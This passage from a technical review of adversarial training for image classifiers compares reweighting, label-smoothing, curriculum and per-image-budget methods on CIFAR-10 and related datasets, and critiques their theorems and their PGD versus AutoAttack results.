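| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| MART | 82.3% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

GAIRAT leads plain training by six points under PGD but trails it by more than eleven under AutoAttack. (Another table in the same paper lists GAIRAT at 36.3%, which changes the size of the deficit but still leaves GAIRAT behind.) MAIL-AT also gains six points under PGD, but it trails plain training only slightly under AutoAttack. However, Hitaj and colleagues mention that a GAIRAT model trained with extra pseudo-labelled images had scored 59% under AutoAttack, so the drop may depend partly on the training data.

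The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method is not equally robust to all attacks. It says that robust accuracy falls to around 40% under C&W for both GAIRAT and plain adversarial training, and attributes this to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on a different attack. But plain adversarial training also uses PGD, and it keeps 51.6% under C&W in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the mismatch can't explain the difference between the two methods.

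### How reweighting can mislead PGD

GAIRAT weights each training image by how many PGD steps it takes to fool the model. An image that resists ten steps counts as safe and gets almost no weight, even if another attack would easily fool the model. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore describes GAIRAT as reweighting for one given attack. Wang and colleagues found such vulnerable images among those with the maximum step count.

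The near-zero weights probably also keep the differences between the model's logits small. In plain adversarial training, an image that resists the attack still contributes a little gradient, which keeps raising the correct class's logit relative to the others. Under GAIRAT, that gradient almost disappears once the image resists the attack. This would explain why multiplying the logits by ten exposes the weakness.

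Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to a stronger gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's direction must matter more than its size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2023) shows that the cross-entropy gradient pushes an image towards all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then has only 22% of the probability on wrong classes, so most of the push goes towards classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the rival's share to 99.7%, so the attack pushes almost entirely towards the rival, even though the model's decisions stay the same. Small logits therefore cause the reverse of the failure that very large logits cause,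 but both make PGD overstate robustness.

### Which methods survive AutoAttack

MART and MAIL-TRADES both keep an advantage over plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, MART leads it by 3.5 points on ResNet-18 and by 2.9 on a wide residual network (51.4% against 48.5%). Hou and colleagues measured a lead of only one point on ResNet-18, but their AutoAttack accuracy for plain training looks too high because it exceeds their accuracy under 100-step PGD. It is unclear how much of MART's gain comes from its weighting of examples, because MART also changes the loss on the attacked image.

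MAIL-TRADES gives a cleaner comparison, since plain TRADES is the same method without the weights. Under AutoAttack, the weights add 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.5 on the wide network, from 53.4% to 53.9%. Clean accuracy falls by more than two points in both cases. Strengthening the consistency term in TRADES also raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the same trade-off.

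The methods that hold up best apply mild weights to the consistency term and leave every image with its full classification loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a GAIRAT version of TRADES, which instead weights the clean classification loss. It reached 44.4% under AutoAttack, well below the 48.1% of plain TRADES. But mild weights on the consistency term don't always help. When Wang and colleagues added MAIL's weights to MART, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.2%.

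### Weighting classes, adding variants and changing the order

Hou and colleagues weighted pairs of classes instead of individual images. They noticed that untargeted attacks still push images into predictable classes, with more than 40% of attacked dog images classified as cats. Their method, SPAT, compares an image's features with a prototype for each class and multiplies the logit of each wrong class by its similarity plus a constant, 0.2 by default. For a dog image with a similarity of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.1 to "ship", the factors are 0.8 and 0.3, so confusion with cats is penalized more. SPAT also adds a stricter consistency term. With SPAT, the share of attacked dogs classified as cats fell to 30.6%.

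SPAT scored 58.3% against MART's 54.9% under 20-step PGD, but only 48.1% against 47.9% under AutoAttack, a difference well within the variation between runs. The evidence that the class weights help comes only from PGD tests, which is a particular weakness for a method that rescales logits.

A newer approach gives the model more versions of a hard image instead of giving the same image more weight. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced FairAT in *Fairness is essential for robustness* to reduce the gap in robust accuracy between classes. The method identifies hard examples by their high cross-entropy and uses data augmentation to make them more diverse. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, they report gains of 2.13 points in average robust accuracy and 4.50 points for the weakest class, but don't name the attack used for these headline figures. Extra variants should make it harder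 for the model to memorise a single picture, which is the main risk of raising its weight, but they can't correct a wrong label.

Li and colleagues instead change the order in which the model sees the images, keeping each image's weight in the loss the same. Their method is for dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class and, despite the name, needs no teacher model. In each epoch, it attacks the synthetic images, estimates each image's robust margin and builds batches from the smallest margin to the largest. With ten synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10, this ordering alone raised average robust accuracy across their attacks from 24.8% to 26.7%. A separate loss that pulls clean and attacked images of the same class together and pushes other classes away brought it to 28.4%. Under PGD, the full method reached 29.1%, compared with 24.0%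 for the best earlier method.

Those figures come from a small network and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. The synthetic images are also a special case, because the method keeps adjusting them during distillation. A hard image in CIFAR-10 doesn't change, nor does its label if it is wrong, and a model trained on it many times may learn nothing that helps with other images.

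## The view that hard examples are only memorised

If a model can fit a hard image only through details peculiar to that image, giving the image extra weight in training will make the model worse. Dong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues defend versions of this view. They favour softening the labels of hard images or giving those images less weight.

### Fitting attacked images with random labels

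Random labels are a direct test of memorisation, because neither the image nor the rest of the dataset predicts them. Networks can fit them perfectly in ordinary training. Dong and colleagues tested whether this also holds in adversarial training by replacing the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and training wide residual networks against 10-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255.

TRADES reached almost 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Plain PGD training never converged, although both methods fit the true labels almost perfectly. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget did not make PGD training converge.

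The difference probably comes from the clean loss in TRADES. For about the first 25 epochs, the TRADES model memorised clean images while its robust training accuracy stayed flat, and only then did it begin to fit the attacked ones. Plain PGD training has to fit attacked images from the start, and those images change whenever the weights do. Dong and colleagues limit how much this can disturb the gradient:

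$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

$J$ is the loss on the attacked image, $L$ is the loss on the clean one, and $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. When two sets of weights are nearly identical, the first term on the right is close to zero but $2\epsilon K$ remains, so a tiny update may still change the gradient a lot. The inequality only sets an upper limit, but their measurements showed that the PGD gradient does jump. Small random changes to the weights altered it abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed much more smoothly. When they began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the attacked one, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

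This weakens the capacity argument for GAIRAT. A wide residual network can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels throughout the region that PGD searches around each image, so when an attacked image stays unfitted, the cause may be the course of training more than a lack of capacity. But the experiment only shows that networks can memorise attacked images, not whether they fit correctly labelled hard images in the same way. As evidence that they do, Dong and colleagues point out that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where a one-hot label suits the attacked image better. This is also consistent with any other explanation in which stronger attacks make the task harder.

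### Hard examples in a Gaussian mixture

Liu and colleagues show mathematically how a classifier can come to rely on noise even when every label is correct. Their data come from a mixture of $K$ components, and an example from component $k$ follows

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\, r_k u,\; I),$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The noise is the same everywhere, so a component with a small $r_k$ has a weak signal and produces hard examples. The classifier is logistic regression with more input dimensions than training examples.

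If some classifier can separate the training data under attack, adversarial training converges to the direction with the widest margin between the classes. With enough dimensions, this is very likely also the direction of the smallest weight vector that reproduces every training label exactly. Such a vector uses both the shared direction $u$ and the random noise in individual examples, and using that noise is literally memorisation. The weaker the signal, the more the vector has to rely on the noise.

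Theorem 2 gives the robust test error on the whole mixture after training only on component $l$:

$$R(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_{k} p_k\, \Phi\big(\epsilon - r_k\, g(r_l)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of component $k$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The function $g$ measures how closely the learned direction matches $u$ and increases with $r_l$. Training on easier examples therefore gives lower robust error on every component, including the hard ones.

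According to a corollary, the advantage of easy examples grows with the budget. Suppose $r_k\,g$ is 2 for a model trained on easy examples and 1 for a model trained on hard ones. Without an attack, their errors are 2.3% and 15.9%. At $\epsilon = 1$ they are 15.9% and 50%, so the gap grows from 13.6 points to 34.1. The formula implies that the gap peaks at $\epsilon = 1.5$, halfway between the two values of $r_k\,g$, and falls back to 34.1 points at $\epsilon = 2$. The corollary does not include this peak, and its only limit on the growth is that the training data must stay separable.

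A more basic limitation is that the theorem compares training only on hard examples with training only on the same number of easy ones. It shows that a model learns less from a hard example than from an easy one. It doesn't compare training on easy examples alone with training on easy and hard examples together, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to drop the hard ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that a nonlinear model with a low loss on attacked hard examples must have a Lipschitz constant above a certain bound. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in input that causes it. The bound rises with the difficulty of the examples and with the attack budget. Difficulty in this theorem is the variance of the label given the image, so the result covers ambiguous and mislabelled images, whereas the mixture model covers correctly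 labelled images with a weak signal.

They also estimated the constant for ResNet-18 models, each adversarially trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The estimates were about 145,000 for the easiest images, 936,000 for random ones and 5.7 million for the hardest. They increase with difficulty, as predicted, but they are upper bounds on the constant, while the theorem gives a lower bound. A model can also be very steep in some region without being vulnerable near typical test images.

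### A feature that works only in training

Lee and colleagues add a memorisation feature to the earlier toy model, which has one strong input and many weak ones. The table gives the mean of each input, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Inputs marked 0 are exactly zero, and all others have variance 1.

| Input | Normal example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
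| Each non-robust feature | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorisation feature | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The budget lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so an attack can reverse the non-robust features but can only weaken the robust one. Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples then gives the non-robust features no weight and divides the rest:

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorisation}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

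Two theorems follow from these weights:

- **Theorem 6:** on unseen normal examples, clean and robust accuracy both fall as $n$ rises.
- **Theorem 7:** on unseen hard examples, clean accuracy rises with $n$ while robust accuracy falls.

Under these theorems, having more hard examples always reduces robustness but can raise or lower overall clean accuracy. By a corollary, overall clean accuracy rises as long as $n^3 \le \beta m^3$. This would explain why hard examples seem to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

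Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. Assumption 1 states that a hard example has only non-robust and memorisation features, and that the memorisation feature becomes non-robust on unseen data. If so, nothing a hard example adds could help a model under attack. To support this, Lee and colleagues report that models trained without the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images classified none of those images correctly under attack, while models trained with them classified up to 100% correctly. They take the first group's failure as proof that the images have no robust features. But the hard images may share robust features that the easier ones lack, and removing all 5,000 at once would leave no examples from which a model could learn those features.

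### The theorems without a bias

The proof of Theorem 6 also needs the classifier to have a non-zero bias $b$, a constant that it adds to every score. Clean accuracy on normal examples is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\eta + g) + \Phi(\eta - g)\big], \qquad g = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m},$$

where $g$ now stands for the bias relative to the weight on the robust feature. The number of hard examples enters only through $g$. With $b = 0$, clean accuracy is $\Phi(\eta)$ and robust accuracy, by the same formula, is $\Phi(\eta-\epsilon)$, however many hard examples the training set contains.

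Zero is the natural value for the bias. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so any other value lowers accuracy, and the optimisation problem that produces the weights doesn't include a bias. A finite sample could still produce a small bias by chance, but its effect would be tiny. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.01 points. With $b = 0.5$, it lowers accuracy by 0.17 points.

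Theorem 7 is more sensitive to the bias. The figures here use $\beta = 0.2$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, again with 40,000 normal examples. With 1,000 hard examples in training, the bias outweighs the memorisation feature, and the model gets 50% of unseen hard examples right with or without an attack. With 10,000, clean accuracy rises to 57.3% and robust accuracy falls to 39.1%, as the theorem predicts. Without a bias, clean accuracy is 57.9% and robust accuracy is 38.2% for any positive number of hard examples. The corollary about clean accuracy is also weaker, because the change it describes is proportional to $b^2$.

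The derivation also assumes that the attack never changes an input that is exactly zero, although a real attacker could shift that input by $\epsilon$ like any other. If the attacker can do this at test time, a model without a bias has robust accuracy $\Phi(\eta - \epsilon - \epsilon n/m)$ on normal examples. In the example above, this accuracy falls from 69.1% to 64.6% when the 10,000 hard examples are added. This makes half of Theorem 6 hold but reverses half of Theorem 7, because robust accuracy on unseen hard examples now rises with $n$. Allowing the shift also explains the measured 0% better than the original formula does, because a model that has learned only the robust feature gets every hard example wrong once the attacker can move that feature from zero to the wrong side.

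Allowing the same attack during training changes the weights too. The memorisation feature then gets no weight unless hard examples make up more than $\epsilon/\eta$ of the training set, which here means more than half. Below that share, hard examples are neither memorised nor harmful. This happens because the derivation treats the loss as linear, so the weights depend only on the average example, whereas under a real loss the examples not yet fitted keep changing the weights. The theoretical model is useful for illustrating memorisation, but the theorems are weak evidence that hard examples cause the loss of robustness.

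### Targets from the model's own predictions

The remedies can still work even if the theory behind them is incomplete. Dong and colleagues use temporal ensembling, a technique from semi-supervised learning. It keeps a running average $p_i$ of the model's predictions on each clean training image and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f(x_i)$$

The training loss then gains a penalty for straying from that average:

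$$L\big(f(x_i'), y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f(x_i') - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_i'$ is the attacked image and $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The penalty weight $w$ rises gradually to 30. If the average gives the labelled class a probability of 0.5 and the model suddenly predicts 0.9, the average moves only to 0.54. Early in training the model fits easy images but its predictions on hard ones remain uncertain, and the average preserves that uncertainty. After the learning-rate cut, the penalty pushes against fully confident predictions on the hard images.

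Self-adaptive training, a method from 2020, goes further by replacing the labels with moving averages of the model's predictions. The table compares both methods with other remedies, using Dong and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which filters the other's training data to remove examples that look mislabelled.

| Method | Clean accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final epoch |
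|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 82.7% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Co-teaching | 81.9% | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.8% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 50.6% | 49.6% |

Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training perform almost equally well. Both remove most of the decline late in training and also beat plain training at its best epoch, so they do more than replace early stopping. Uniform label smoothing still loses 4.6 points by the end of training, which suggests that the benefit depends on treating images differently from one another.

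Liu and colleagues found that self-adaptive training gave the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 images much smaller weights than the easiest tenth. The model was also much more accurate on hard images when scored against the adapted targets than against the original labels, so the method fitted many of these images by changing their targets. This helps if the original label was wrong, but it reinforces the model's mistake on a rare image that was labelled correctly.

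They then adapted the idea to fast adversarial training, which saves time by reusing perturbations from the previous epoch. Mixing the label with a moving average of the model's predictions raised a wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 51.2%. Keeping the labels and weighting each image by the model's probability for the correct class raised it only to about 46%. When Lee and colleagues tried both methods in full adversarial training, mixing raised accuracy under a strong attack by one point, but training with the weighting collapsed, with clean accuracy of only 26%. A model may never learn badly classified images if they get almost no weight, though it is unclear why the faster version didn't also collapse.

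### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), the method of Lee and colleagues, sets each target from the accumulated 0-1 loss on the clean image up to epoch 90, rescaled to a score $S_i$ from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. From then on, the labelled class gets a target probability of

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,S_i,$$

and each of the other $C-1$ classes gets $(1-\lambda_i)/(C-1)$. The setting $\lambda$ is the probability for the hardest image, 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

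Take an image labelled "cat", the fourth class, which the model misclassified in 45 of the 90 epochs. If the counts for the whole dataset run from 0 to 90, then $S_i = 0.5$ and $\lambda_i = 0.75$. The remaining 0.25 goes equally to the other nine classes:

$$(0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.75,\ 0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.028,\ 0.028)$$

The easiest images keep their one-hot labels. The hardest give the labelled class 0.5 and each of the others 0.056.

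Theorem 9 is meant to justify the proportional rule. Each example now has a robust feature of strength $\alpha_i$ and a memorisation feature of strength $\gamma_i$, and the aim is to maximise the weight on the first minus the weight on the second. According to the theorem, the best $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\alpha_i$. But for two classes the quantity to maximise is, apart from constants,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(\alpha_i - \gamma_i), \qquad 0.5 \le \lambda_i \le 1.$$

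Because this is linear in each $\lambda_i$, the best value of each is at one end of its range. An example with $\alpha_i > \gamma_i$ should keep its full label, and one with $\alpha_i < \gamma_i$ should get 0.5, which with two classes carries no information about the label. If $\alpha_i-\gamma_i$ is 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 for three examples, the best values are 1, 1 and 0.5. A proportional answer would be right if the constraint fixed the length of the vector of $\lambda_i$, but here it limits each one separately. The proof also sets $\gamma_i$ equal to a negative multiple of $\alpha_i$, although both have to lie between 0 and 1. Once corrected, the theorem supports discarding examples past a threshold, which is the approach DPLS was meant to improve on. Gradual smoothing still makes sense in practice when the threshold is unknown.

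The experimental evidence is stronger. Lee and colleagues tested DPLS on four datasets against adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack comparable to AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy for a wide residual network with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD training | PGD training with DPLS | TRADES | TRADES with DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
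| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 29.3% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| SVHN | 35.2% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| STL-10 | 33.1% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.1% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changes, falling from 87.2% to 87.1% with PGD training and from 85.7% to 85.4% with TRADES. DPLS gains about two points over PGD training under both PGD and A³, so weaker gradients are unlikely to explain the improvement. It also gains a point under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients. On SVHN, however, DPLS gains almost 24 points under PGD but only seven under A³, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge an effect resembling gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks miss a model's weaknesses. The results include no measure of variation between runs, which matters most for the smaller gains.

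On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing with the same average strength reached 52.0% accuracy under A³, two points less than DPLS, so concentrating the smoothing on hard images seems to matter. Reducing the weight of hard images, using the same difficulty scores, gave 53.2% and lowered clean accuracy by a point. Softer labels seem to let the model use some of the information in hard images that is lost when their weight is reduced.

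DPLS also raised MART's accuracy under the A³ attack from 52.2% to 53.2%, even though MART gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong. The two views conflict less in practice than in theory, perhaps because MART strengthens the consistency term while DPLS softens the label.

### Sharper labels for hard classes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, vary the smoothing by class, and in the opposite direction. They want to reduce the gap in robust accuracy between classes, so they give the weak classes sharper labels, which they regard as stronger supervision.

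They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same label smoothing for every class, which gave the labelled class a probability of 0.8. They then raised this to 0.95 for hard classes and lowered it to 0.65 for easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the two hardest classes, while the average rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%. Their full method makes the same adjustment to a teacher model's soft labels, sharpening them for the classes on which the student currently makes more errors.

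Zhao and colleagues' result makes it harder to claim that softer labels are better wherever robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't directly contradict the DPLS results. A hard class contains many easy images, and sharper labels may help the model learn those. A hard image in an easy class gets a softer label under either rule. The rules conflict only over hard images in hard classes and easy images in easy classes. DPLS doesn't seem to harm the weaker classes either. When Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes, DPLS raised accuracy under A³ by 1.0 point on the easy classes and by 3.5 points on the hard ones.

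### Less weight for atypical images

Xu and colleagues used memorisation scores to find atypical images, and they distinguish harmful ones from benign ones. Their method, benign adversarial training, tries to avoid fitting atypical images that damage other predictions, such as the plate that looks like an apple, while still fitting the benign ones. Their claim is narrower than that of Lee and colleagues because it allows that some atypical images are worth learning.

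Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, avoid the cost of computing memorisation scores. Their method, MeoW, learns a codebook of 2,048 prototypes, which are points in the space of the network's features. It then measures the distance $d$ from each image's features to the nearest prototype and sets two weights:

$$w_{\text{attacked}} = e^{-d/10}, \qquad w_{\text{clean}} = e^{d/10}$$

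For an image at distance 1, the weights are 0.90 on the attacked version and 1.11 on the clean one. At distance 5, they are 0.61 and 1.65. The model therefore still learns to recognise atypical images, but training puts less emphasis on classifying them correctly under attack. The codebook adds only about 0.01 seconds to each training batch.

With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, MeoW raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.5% to 53.9% for plain adversarial training and from 53.0% to 55.6% for TRADES. Clean accuracy rose by 1.0 and 0.7 points, respectively. These are averages over five runs, and the gains are several times the reported variation. The TRADES comparison is more informative, because applying MeoW to plain adversarial training also adds a loss on clean examples.

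It is less certain that MeoW works by ignoring atypical images. Zhang and colleagues update the codebook only with the features of images that the model currently misclassifies, so the prototypes may represent common mistakes more than typical members of a class. An unusual image far from every prototype gets less weight, but one that resembles many other misclassified images keeps most of its weight. Zhang and colleagues present this weighting as a way to keep the focus on misclassified images and those near the decision boundary, which is also the aim of GAIRAT and MART.

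## The view that too much robustness is demanded of hard examples

MeoW reduces the robustness demanded of atypical images by lowering their weight. Other methods reduce it by weakening the attack, some only for hard images and others for every image early in training. The assumption behind these methods is that a hard image can have the right label and useful features, and still be a poor image on which to demand the same prediction everywhere within 8/255.

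Liu and colleagues also lean toward this view, although they blame hard images for robust overfitting. When they added training images in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, the extra images improved the model only with early stopping. They concluded that hard images can help if training adapts to them, and that methods that reduce robust overfitting do this by changing either the image or its target.

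Full robustness on these images is possible in principle. *Robust Alignment* cites Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that images of different classes in common datasets usually lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart. No perturbed image can then be within the budget of images from two different classes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the training data exists. The complaint has to be that adversarial training is bad at finding such a classifier, or finds one that works poorly on new images.

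### Raising the attack strength in stages

The oldest version of this idea starts training with a weaker attack on all images. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Liu and Song, 2018) measures attack strength by the number of PGD steps, $k$. If PGD starts from the clean image with a step size of 2/255, each step can change a colour value by at most 2/255, so PGD needs four steps to reach the limit of 8/255. A small $k$ therefore limits the perturbation much as a small budget would.

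Their method, CAT, starts training at attack strength $k = 0$. After every epoch, it measures the share of validation images on which no attack of strength up to $k$ succeeds. If that share hasn't risen for ten epochs, CAT restores the weights from ten epochs earlier and raises $k$ by one.

The designer of a curriculum still has to choose a measure of attack strength and a rule for raising it. A later curriculum, DAT, replaces the step count with a score called FOSC, which approaches zero as the attack gets stronger. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), neither CAT nor the next method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), has such a quantitative criterion.

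FAT, introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops PGD once the model misclassifies the image and trains on the result. If two steps of size 2/255 are enough to fool the model, the training image differs from the original by at most 4/255 per colour value. If the attack keeps failing, PGD runs for the full number of steps. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks become stronger without a schedule.

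Jingfeng Zhang was the first author of both this paper and the one that introduced GAIRAT. The two methods use almost the same signal in opposite ways. If PGD fools the model on an image in a few steps, GAIRAT gives the image more weight, whereas FAT gives it a weaker perturbation. The FAT paper reports better results than CAT, DAT and plain adversarial training.

### A separate budget for each image

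Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the perturbation budget depend on the image. When the model classifies an image correctly, MMA estimates the image's distance to the decision boundary and trains with a perturbation of about that size. An image 3/255 from the boundary gets a budget of about 3/255, which grows if training pushes the boundary away. Misclassified images get no perturbation.

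HAT, which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed in 2022, has a similar aim. They argue that adversarial training creates larger margins than necessary, which lowers clean accuracy, and they reduce the excess by adding artificial "helper" examples to the training data.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues ran the plain training themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

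| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| HAT | 59.2% | 23.8% |
| MMA | 60.6% | 18.4% |

MMA gains four points of clean accuracy and loses more than six under AutoAttack. For a network of similar size on CIFAR-10, Wang and Liu report that MMA reaches 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. Both are poor trade-offs. HAT does better, gaining 2.6 points and losing 1.3, but neither method's results suggest that the extra robustness was useless. Giving each example its own perturbation budget seems to move the model along the accuracy-robustness trade-off, much as a weaker consistency term does in TRADES.

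### Starting with standard training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, criticise the staged curriculum on two grounds. The first is that, in their tests, CAT often improved clean accuracy over plain adversarial training but did not reliably improve robust accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

Their second objection is that CAT requires too much computation. It attacks the validation images after every epoch and discards the last ten epochs of each stage, which would total 80 epochs with strengths from zero to seven. The 2021 survey lists shorter training time as an advantage of curricula, because weak attacks need fewer PGD steps. Both can be right, depending on how long each stage lasts and how much computation the validation adds.

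Their alternative, Adversarial Evolution Training (AET), has only two stages. The model trains on clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and on full-strength PGD examples for the remaining 80. CAT also starts from a strength of zero, so AET is close to CAT without the stages in between. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
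| Plain adversarial training | 71.0% | 41.0% | 35.7% |
| AET | 72.4% | 41.2% | 36.6% |
| CAT | 73.0% | 40.7% | 34.6% |

In two other CIFAR-10 comparisons in the same paper, AET led by 1.7 and 2.8 points in clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it led by half a point in one comparison and had no lead in the other. AET probably improves clean accuracy in this setting, but its effect on robustness is too small to distinguish from chance.

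All these models have low robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training reaches about 36% under AutoAttack in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but 46.7% in Wang and Liu's. The gap is larger for TRADES, which reaches 19.6% in the former and 47.6% in the latter. Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser and standard network designs from a software library, and tested the model from the last epoch. Any of these choices could contribute to the gap. An easier start may help a poorly tuned training run more than a well-tuned one.

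The saving in time is easier to believe. An epoch of standard training took 19 seconds and an epoch of adversarial training took 124, so replacing 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with standard ones cuts total training time by 17%. Up to 30 could be replaced without any loss of robustness. Replacing 50 lowered robust accuracy from 40.1% to 36.8% and clean accuracy from 67.5% to 64.0%. Clean accuracy may have fallen despite the extra training on clean images because switching later leaves less time for adversarial training to rebuild the model's features.

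After the switch, robust accuracy rises steeply within about five epochs, and sometimes within one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the features the model has already learned, which adversarial training only has to refine. They support the idea with a bound on the final model's risk under attack:

$$\text{risk under attack} \;\le\; \text{average training loss} \;+\; \frac{L}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T} d_t \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

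The first term averages the loss over all $T$ rounds of training. In the second term, $d_t$ is the distance that the distribution of training images moves between round $t-1$ and round $t$, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the input. The paper suggests that standard training shortens these moves when they are measured in the model's features.

This argument has a gap where AET differs from plain training. The derivation of the first term assumes that the risk in the last round is no greater than the average over all rounds. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of clean images for 20 epochs, then on 60% of attacked images for 80 epochs. The average is 52%, which is less than the final 60%, so the assumption fails. Standard training is also unlikely to bring clean and attacked images closer together in the model's features. Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests that it moves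 them further apart, because it tends to make a model use the features that an attack can change most.

Starting with the clean loss doesn't prevent memorisation either. When Dong and colleagues moved gradually from the clean loss to the adversarial loss, plain PGD training could fit random labels.

### Smaller logit changes where the defence fails

Wang and Liu claim that models learn hard images too well in adversarial training. Curricula, individual budgets and reweighting tend to be based on the opposite assumption, that a model gets these images wrong under attack because it hasn't learned them well enough.

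Their evidence comes from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each test image, Wang and Liu compare the logits before and after a perturbation and take the mean squared difference. Adversarial training aims to keep the model's output stable within the budget, so they treat a small difference as a sign that the model has learned the image well. They then compare images that the model classifies correctly after the perturbation (successes) with those it gets wrong (failures), in three settings:

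| Training | Perturbation in the test | Which images' logits change more |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Random | Failures |
| Randomly perturbed images | Random | Failures, by less |
| PGD adversarial training | 20-step PGD | Successes |

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 with a network of similar size, and on Tiny-ImageNet with a larger one. Wang and Liu infer that the decision boundary must lie closer to the failures, since a smaller change flips them. Further training for consistency would then be counterproductive, because it would teach the model to treat the perturbation as noise instead of using it to place the boundary better.

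A plain squared difference, however, does not adjust for the size of the logits. In a two-class problem, a model might be confident about one image, with a logit of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and unsure about a second image, with logits of 1 and 0. Suppose an attack changes the first image's logits to 6 and 1, and the second's to 0.2 and 0.6.

| | Confident image | Uncertain image |
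|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the attack | Still correct | Wrong |
| Mean squared change in logits | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the original lead lost | 50% | 140% |
| KL divergence between the probabilities | 0.006 | 0.22 |

By Wang and Liu's measure, the model has learned the uncertain image much better, but that image's output changed far more relative to the correct class's initial lead. The uncertain image is also less consistent by KL divergence, which TRADES and MART use to enforce consistency. Images with low confidence are the easiest to flip and can easily have small logits, so the finding could arise without any excess learning. A simple check would be to divide each change by the image's original lead or by the size of its logits.

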